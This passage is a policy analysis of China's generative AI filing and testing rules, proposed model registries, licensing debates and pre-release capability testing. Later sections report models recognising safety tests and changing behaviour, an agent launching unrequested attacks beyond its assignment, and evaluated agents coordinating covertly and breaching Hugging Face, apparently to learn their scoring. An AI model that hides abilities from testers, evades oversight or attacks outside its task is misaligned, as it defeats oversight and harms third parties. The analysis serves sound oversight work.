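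The provider then assesses its own service or pays an outside agency to do it. For every clause in the TC260 document, the report must state, with evidence, whether the service conforms, does not conform, or is not covered by the clause. A provider that fails a clause can continue its application by showing that a different measure has the same effect or explaining how it plans to comply later. At least three responsible people sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of its legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles.

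A company applies to the cyberspace office where it is based. That office checks the documents and tests the service, then passes the case to the national regulator, which does its own review and issues a filing number. The Interim Measures set no pass mark or deadline for this stage. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 large models had completed filing in the city, more than anywhere else in China.

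The regulator publishes the names of the services that succeed. Providers must then show the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page, so a customer can check whether an app runs on a filed model.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Providers completed almost 500 national filings in those ten months, more than in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services. They also exclude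 applications that the regulator rejected or companies withdrew.

After filing, a provider must report changes and cancel the filing when the service ends. Apple filed its Apple Intelligence service for phones in July 2026 and had to complete a further filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a November headline from Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Changes to the model itself get less outside attention. Under the TC260 document, the provider repeats its own assessment after "important" updates, but the document does not define "important". A developer could therefore make a model much more capable through further training and decide for itself that the update was not important.

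### What the tests measure

TC260 wrote the first version of the tests as a technical document in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then made them a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups and call for the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all.

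| Group of risks | Number of risks | One example | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by region of origin | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Infringing privacy | 20 | 140 |
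| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical content | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three quarters of those cover political content and discrimination. The provider decides how to distribute the other 870 of the 2,000, and should update the question bank at least once a month.

To test the model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider repeats the test with software, using keyword lists and classification models (programs that sort text into categories), and at least 90% of the answers must again pass.

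Another test measures how often the model refuses questions. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on 300 or more from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every political question will fail.

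The training data must also pass checks. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be clean.

These numbers give companies a clear target, but they are less exact than they look. By a standard binomial calculation, a model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions on average still has about a one-in-ten chance of passing by refusing at least 285 out of 300. A larger problem is that the provider writes the questions and can meet every minimum with easy ones. This makes the regulator's own trial of the service the more important check.

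A pass rate also suits some harms better than others. If a chatbot gives occasional biased answers, making them less frequent reduces the overall harm. But one complete answer may be enough to help someone build a weapon, and a model that gave such an answer to one question in ten could still pass a test that requires a 90% pass rate.

Among its changes, the national standard requires providers to check for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also requires models that run on a phone to have a built-in module that screens their output and keeps logs. But it moves the figures for refusals into an appendix marked "for reference". According to the introduction to the English translation, the stricter measures may be difficult to enforce because Chinese companies compete so intensely and update their models so quickly.

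### What filing does not reach

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model, have it write code for the next one and give it access to company systems, all without filing. If the model escaped control or someone stole its weights before any public release, the regulator would have no information about the model from the filing procedure.

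The tests also omit most dangerous capabilities. The 31 risks include no category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a broad item such as "endangering national security" might catch some harmful answers. One sentence in the 2024 TC260 document did tell providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test questions or pass rate for these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard does not repeat the sentence.

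These gaps make sense if the aim was to control what chatbots tell the public. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describes the Interim Measures as chiefly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The procedure is useful for frontier risks mainly because hundreds of providers now prepare safety reports before launch and officials have a routine for examining them. The government could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that routine, though it would still have to extend the duty to internal use.

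### Whether filing is a licence in practice

In the legal texts, filing is a lesser requirement than a licence. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately covers cases where other laws require a permit. The 2022 algorithm rules, to which Article 17 refers, let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts and give incomplete documents as the only ground for rejection. The procedure is also called filing because, under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a permit requirement through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a policy tracker entry, classifies the procedure as a "business registration requirement".

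Filing looks quite different in practice. State media describe it as a condition of public launch, as in Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. The newsletter AI Safety in China likened it to licensing, and journalists routinely call a completed filing an approval, as in Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China* and the state-run China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

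Apple's case also shows that the regulator can keep a product off the market for a year or more without formally refusing it. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Apple began submitting parts of its system in early 2025 and that China suspended the review that June. Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026, after adapting the service with Alibaba and Baidu. Apple is a foreign company in a politically sensitive position, so its delay is weak evidence of what a Chinese start-up can expect.

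The regulator can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the violation and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. It can also have other agencies block services based abroad that break the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign. That total is not broken down by offence, so it does not show how many of the products had failed to file.

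For a public chatbot, filing works as a licence, but companies do not get the protections that Chinese law gives applicants for a formal licence, including a deadline for the decision and written reasons for a refusal. The informality lets officials adjust their demands as models change, but it leaves companies to guess what those demands are.

### Ethics review before development

A second Chinese procedure, ethics review of AI research and development, starts much earlier. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures for it on 2 April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions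 permit", but the final text drops that phrase. An institution can also pay an outside service centre to do the review.

The ethics measures cover research that the filing procedure exempts. The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, applied to AI work in China that may raise ethical risks for human health, dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and it expressly included scientific research and technology development. A company training a model for its own staff could therefore need an ethics review even though it would never have to file.

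Some high-risk projects must also pass a second review by outside experts. China's 2023 general rules on science ethics, on which the AI measures build, require this review for three kinds of AI work: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A general-purpose chatbot could well fall into the second group. The list does not include models that could help someone build a weapon.

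Under the same general rules, a committee normally re-examines an approved project at least every 12 months, or every six months if the project needed the second expert review. Regular reviews suit AI development reasonably well because a model's abilities can change a great deal during a project. However, six months is still a long time at the current pace of releases, and a developer might finish training a model between two reviews.

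The reviewers' independence is a weak point. A company's own committee judges projects that the company's business depends on. Outsourced reviews have some safeguard, because the final measures forbid one service centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology plans to help write the supporting standards and is also exploring whether to open a service centre, so it could end up selling reviews against criteria it helped set. Those standards were still to come when the measures appeared, so it was unclear what evidence a committee would need before approving the training of a frontier model.

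### Registries proposed abroad

Some researchers outside China want the state to know about frontier models without having to approve them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national databases in which developers enter each qualifying model before deployment. They explicitly exclude licensing and mandatory safety standards. Most of what they ask for is information that a developer already has:

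- the developer's identity, and whether the model is open source;
- its number of parameters and a general description of its architecture;
- the computation, hardware and data that went into training;
- how the developer protects the model from theft;
- the results of any tests, the model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release.

Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. To reduce paperwork, they could group related models into families and keep full records only for the most capable ones. The threshold would be high enough to exclude the models of September 2024 but low enough to include the next generation.

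A Chinese filing mostly covers the content of the training data and the model's output to users, while this registry would cover the scale of the training and the security of the weights, which are more relevant to weapons and theft. But developers would report only the tests they had chosen to run. If a company had never checked whether its model could help with a cyberattack, the registry would show that no result existed, and the government would have no power to demand one.

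McKernon and colleagues would rely on customers to enforce registration. Companies that use a frontier model would have to check that it is on the registry, so an unregistered model would lose its business customers. Fines set as a percentage of annual turnover would back this up. China's rule that services may build only on filed foundation models creates much the same pressure. In both systems, this pressure has little effect on people who download a model and run it privately.

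Proponents of registering frontier models defend the idea mainly by comparison with other industries. A US company has to name an agent to receive legal papers, so that the authorities and injured people know where to serve a lawsuit. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps one of products that contain nuclear material. The comparison is most useful where a single law combines several duties, as the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, does. Companies must register every substance they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year, but need special authorisation only for substances of high concern. An AI law could likewise require registration for all frontier models and licences for a few.

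The registry would also be a target for attackers, because it would describe both the leading models and the security around them. McKernon and colleagues want it to be confidential and run by governments themselves, with little outsourcing. But a government that cannot protect the registry would do better to collect less information.

Western governments have adopted limited forms of registration. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of these models. This can alert the authorities during training, earlier than a duty to register before deployment would. The American reporting duty under President Biden's executive order ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

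### The dispute over licensing

The main Chinese proposal for licensing is the "negative list" in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law, first released in August 2023. The term comes from Chinese investment policy, where businesses may enter any field that is not on the list. Developers and providers of listed AI products would need a permit first, while all other products would need only filing. Permit applicants would have to show that they had staff and safety systems to match the risk.

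This would concentrate official scrutiny more than the current procedure, under which a novelty chatbot and a leading general-purpose model go through broadly the same filing. A short list would let officials spend most of their time on the products that could do the most damage. Because the permit covers development, it could also reach a model that a company never releases. The permit would rest on an act of the legislature, so applicants would have the legal protections that filing lacks. The approach depends on the list staying short, but officials who fear blame for an accident have a strong reason to add items and little reason to remove them.

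Licensing has also had support in the United States. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress has not enacted it. Bengio et al. and Anderljung et al. were also open to licensing, but only in the most dangerous cases.

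Many critics reply that licences would protect the companies that already lead the market. Much of the cost of an application is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. If an application cost $2 million, it would add 40% to the cost of a $5 million model but only 2% to the cost of a $100 million model. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that covers every chatbot, but fairly weak against one limited to the largest training runs, whose developers can afford to apply.

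China's experience partly supports the critics. Companies have completed more than a thousand filings, so the procedure has not closed the market. But small firms have a strong incentive to choose the lighter local registration, which requires them to build on a model that another company has already filed. Local registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since using an existing model is much cheaper than training one, but the rule also favours the companies that own filed models.

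A related worry is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Companies subject to China's rules helped write the tests. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI helped draft the TC260 document, and DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the national standard. A newcomer therefore has to pass a test that its competitors helped design. This does not prove that the companies made the tests easy, and some of the requirements, such as a keyword list of 10,000 entries with weekly updates, create real work for them. Defenders of licensing answer that a regulator needs the companies' technical knowledge and can limit their influence by hiring its own experts, publishing drafts and keeping applicants away from decisions about their own products. These measures help, but they all cost money, and a government that wants a licensing system has to budget for them from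 the start.

Delay is the objection with the clearest figures. Beijing's average approval time has fallen to two months, but that is still a large part of a model's commercial life when developers release new versions several times a year. If every significant change needed fresh approval, the wait would also delay safety fixes. A licence could avoid this by allowing safety fixes immediately and requiring a new decision only when a model gains important capabilities. A statute could also set a deadline for the authority, but it would have to specify what happens if the authority misses it. If approval is automatic, an overworked agency could accidentally allow the release of a dangerous model, and if refusal is automatic, it could block a safe one by doing nothing.

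The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not know enough to decide whether a model should be approved. China's regulator can run its procedure because it has turned a vague aim into test questions whose answers can be counted, though it has to trust companies to write most of the questions. No authority has an equally settled pass mark for the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons or that people lose control of it. A licence issued without one could make things worse, because customers and courts might treat it as proof that the model is safe.

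McKernon and colleagues see registration as a way to build the missing expertise, since officials who handle detailed entries on frontier models learn what to look for and gain a basis for later rules. This is a good reason to begin with a registry, which a government could set up without first agreeing on what counts as safe, but a weaker reason to rely on one alone. If a dangerous model appears before officials have learned enough, the government can use the registry to find out who made it but not to stop its release.

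## Tests for dangerous capabilities and the power to block a release

A licensing authority would need a pass mark, and test results are the obvious basis for one. Because a test only measures what a model did in a laboratory, the authority would have to make several judgements before it could use the results to decide whether to allow a release.

### From a test to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, says a capability assessment aims to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

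When a developer wants to release a model that writes code very well, testers start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. The threat could be a criminal gang without skilled hackers that uses the model to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. If the gang could already buy the same attack cheaply from other criminals, the model would add little risk, however well it scored on tests.

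For the capability test, the testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it the software an attacker would have, and have it attack a simulated network. With the safeguards on, the model might refuse, and the testers would not learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. The safeguard test uses the version the public would get. The testers try to make it help with the same attack, often through jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards.

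Someone also has to set a threshold, such as completing the attack in more than 5% of attempts. It is better to set it before testing, because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to accept a borderline result. Cyber thresholds are especially hard to set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that what counts as an "advanced" capability keeps changing because people keep finding new software flaws and repairing old ones.

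An authority could then respond roughly as follows:

| Capability test | Safeguard test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Any result | Allow release, and test again after major upgrades |
| Above the threshold | Safeguards hold | Allow release with monitoring, or to vetted customers first |
| Above the threshold | Safeguards fail | Block release until the developer fixes them |

For an open-weight model, good safeguards are a much weaker reason to allow release, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

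### A safety case for one claim

A safety case combines these steps into a single argument that a reviewer can check. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber risks. The developer divides the main claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence.

For the hospital example, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not enable a gang without skilled hackers to take over a typical hospital's network. It could rest on four narrower claims:

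- To succeed, the gang would have to enter the network, gain an administrator's rights and spread to other machines. The evidence is a study of past attacks.
- The simulated network presents the same obstacles. This makes it a good proxy task, a safer exercise that stands in for the real attack. The evidence is a comparison by security professionals who know hospital networks.
- The testers got close to the model's best performance. The evidence is a record of the tools, instructions and time they gave it.
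- The model failed in all 300 attempts. The evidence is the logs.

The conclusion depends on all four. If a reviewer finds that real hospitals run many outdated machines and the simulation had none, the 300 failures no longer support the main claim. The main advantage of a safety case over a table of scores is that the reviewer can see what the developer assumed.

A developer can make this kind of argument only while the model fails the test. Once the model can carry out the attack, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from using that ability. This is harder to support because users keep inventing new jailbreaks after testing ends.

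The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Venice wanted safety cases to include a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They considered testing by itself too coarse to guarantee that an advanced system is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, they also wanted the case to cover the developer's internal incentives and lines of accountability. No developer could reliably quantify the risk of losing control of a future system, so an authority that applied this standard strictly would have to refuse the most advanced models. Some of the signatories may have intended that result.

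### What repeated attempts can prove

The number of attempts in the fourth claim matters a great deal. Let p be the model's true success rate, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

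| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails ten times could therefore still have a success rate of one in four. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. It gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first look at the network to a complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours for the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

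If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, a standard calculation gives a range of 7% to 65% for its true success rate. The result is very good evidence that the model can succeed, though a poor estimate of how often it does. A regulator can therefore act on a single success, but needs a long series of failures to conclude that a model is incapable.

Long simulated attacks are too expensive to run thousands of times, so partial results are useful. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A model that regularly reaches step 20 but never finishes has a success rate of zero, but its successor may well finish. An authority could set an early-warning threshold at step 20.

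The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. But most hospitals and small firms are not well defended, so the result is still relevant to the threat model above.

Another of the institute's tests in 2026 showed that a threat model should cover attacks an AI system starts on its own, as well as human attackers. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the programs that screen for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, going through the target's software suppliers. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A test that only measures whether a model follows an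 attacker's instructions would miss this behaviour.

Tests also become too easy as models improve, and once models get top scores on a test, it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, while the best models in 2025 had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. A December 2026 headline on the *AI safety* page of AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator, described OpenAI models solving what was reportedly the hardest UK cyber test.

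### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 experts produced with Bengio as chair, found that some models can distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour. In December, another headline on AIAIAI.FYI cited OpenAI as saying that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

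Running more attempts does not help if a model recognises the simulated network and holds back, because it will hold back in all 300 attempts and the formula will still give a reassuring 1%. A model could also refuse harmful requests during the safeguard test but comply after release.

Testers can make a simulation more realistic by using real company files and ordinary-looking tasks. They can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, although a model does not always write down what determines its behaviour. They can also train a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Outside testers need much deeper access than normal customers have to carry out this training. A state that wants to rely on tests should therefore specify in law what access testers get, since a developer may otherwise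 offer them only the finished product.

Some test findings are weakened much more than others when a model knows it is being tested. A model that completes a network attack has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But a model that behaves well may be doing so because it knows it is being tested, so the tester has learned less than the score suggests. This is another reason to treat a failed safety test as stronger evidence than a passed one.

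### Testing in Britain, the United States and the EU

The UK institute tests models before release with the developers' consent. It cannot stop a launch, but it can warn the developer, brief ministers and publish results. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute issued technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Developers have no legal duty to follow the guidance.

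Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let it evaluate advanced models, but it cannot license models or control their release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports. While the pause lasts, outsiders cannot use CAISI's findings to check companies' claims about their own models.

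The Energy Department has a longer record in one narrow field, the spread of nuclear and radiological weapons. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could contribute to that spread. They also worked with the company on classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests. This arrangement makes sense because testers need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, and few companies have staff with the security clearance to hold it.

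An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 extends classified testing to cyberattacks. National security agencies, working with CAISI, are to develop a secret benchmark to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of these systems to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Agencies can use that time to judge whether a model would help attackers more than defenders.

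Under the order, a developer can decline to take part, and the government gains no new power to block a model that does badly. The process concentrates on cyber risks, so it could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology. Publishing the threshold might reveal something about American cyber operations to foreign governments, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat all companies alike. The Asia Society reports that many people in the industry are uncomfortable with classified testing and that some see the voluntary process as the beginning of a licensing system.

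The US government puts more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because of fears that foreign attackers could jailbreak it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety decision because they depend on a user's nationality, and an American criminal could still have used the model.

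The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the Act does not require a licence, so a provider can launch a model without waiting for approval.

### The Senate's blocking proposal

In September 2026, US senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated a bill that would give the federal government a comparable power. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that they aimed to let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would apply only to the most capable models. It would also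 stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks (preemption).

Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

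The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified who runs the safety tests as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the government can block a model but has only the developer's own results, it will have great difficulty defending the decision in court. The bill would also have to settle whether a model stays off the market during a lawsuit. Keeping it off could cost the developer months of sales if the decision was mistaken, but allowing its release would leave the power to block with little effect, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

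The talks did not get much further. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Trump had already said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a joint bill.

The Democrats won control of Congress for 2027. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants robust requirements for third-party evaluation, while Cruz hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still expected an uphill battle. At that point, no federal statute let an American agency block a model's release because it failed a safety test.

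### Benchmarks in China

China's cyberspace regulator can keep an AI service for the public off the market, but it bases that decision mainly on tests of content. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. State-backed institutes and private groups have begun to develop tests for these risks, but they have no power over releases.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute, released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* describes it as the most comprehensive revision since the first version in 2024. The academy added a category for frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for specific industries such as energy and finance.

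The academy has not yet put most of this into practice. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations (invented facts) and the security of coding models. Its results for early 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. The academy also does not name the models in its results, so customers and other agencies cannot act on a bad result.

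A second institute under the same ministry began work on another benchmark in July 2026. It invited companies and experts to help build tests of content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard for generative AI services. It includes automated stress tests and jailbreak attempts, which are useful for checking safeguards. But none of the six dimensions covers the ability to attack a network or design a pathogen, so the benchmark seems likely to add more to China's content and reliability testing than to its knowledge of frontier risks.

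The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform assesses models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It uses existing benchmarks, some of which measure dangerous abilities and others how well a model refuses or resists misuse. From the results it calculates a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index for each model.

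According to Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Some of the underlying results from the third quarter of 2025 were:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
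| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

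Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but no safer. Open-weight and closed models were about equally capable and safe overall, but most of the very top models were closed. Because the platform applies the same tests to Chinese and American models, a regulator can compare them directly, which is impossible with each company's own results.

A 31% rise in the index doesn't mean that attacks became 31% more likely, because the index is not a probability. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or use short exercises, which are cheaper to run than a 32-step attack but less like a real one. For instance, four models did better than human experts at correcting biological protocols, but this doesn't show whether they could help a beginner succeed in a laboratory. The platform also tracks models after their release, so it cannot inform the decision to release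 them.

Concordia reported in AI Safety in China that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 but safety from loss of control stagnated. After launching version 2.0 of the platform in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use different tests or a different scale, so this increase may not be comparable with the percentages from 2025.

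### The objection that release is too late

A check before release protects the public from a model's users, but not from harm the model causes while it is still inside the company, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cyber abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

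Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible. The breach happened during a test, so a pre-release test would not have prevented it. The breach therefore also supports rules on how developers run their tests, such as requiring them to isolate the test environment and to have someone watching who can stop the run.

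Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, creates a similar exposure for much longer. Staff may give an unreleased model access to source code, computing clusters and the training of its successor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It deals with the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. The pilot showed that competing developers will let the same outside group examine their internal systems, but it covered a single month and the companies took part voluntarily.

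Two months after the breach, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to require independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment. In September, OpenAI called for safety cases at an earlier stage, before large training runs. China's ethics reviews also begin before development.

Before training, a developer can present test results only from its previous model and from smaller versions of the new one. Some abilities appear unexpectedly, so these results may not predict what the finished model can do. The safety case therefore also has to describe what the developer will do if the forecast is wrong. It can explain how the developer will isolate the model, how often it will run tests during training, who will monitor the results, and which findings will make it stop. An authority can review this plan in advance and later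 check whether the developer followed it.

Requiring approval before internal use allows a decision based on firmer evidence, because testers have a model to examine by then. The decision also comes before the model gets access to valuable systems. The requirement would have to define internal use, since a company may try out dozens of intermediate versions in a month. One workable rule would require a new assessment when a model first passes a capability threshold, or when staff first let it act without supervision.

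Earlier gates delay research, including research on safety, and the state would have to rely heavily on the developer's honesty. An internal launch, unlike a product launch, is invisible to outsiders unless the company or an employee reports it. A pre-training gate is easier to enforce because a large run needs thousands of chips for months and the operator of the data centre will know about it. For the few developers that train the largest models, the strongest arrangement would be a plan before training, tests before internal use and a decision before release.

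### The shortage of evaluators

Each extra gate requires more people who can judge the evidence, and few exist outside the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is 44 person-weeks on one question at one developer. A government with 20 such specialists, each working 46 weeks a year, could complete about 21 studies of that size annually. If 15 developers each released three major models a year, it would need 45 studies, one per model.

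Some tests take less work, and a regulator could reuse simulations and automate some of the scoring. But models that can tell when they are being tested are harder to assess, because the tester has to examine their reasoning and training as well as their answers. In the same AP report, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. The 30 days in the American executive order are also less than half the time METR had.

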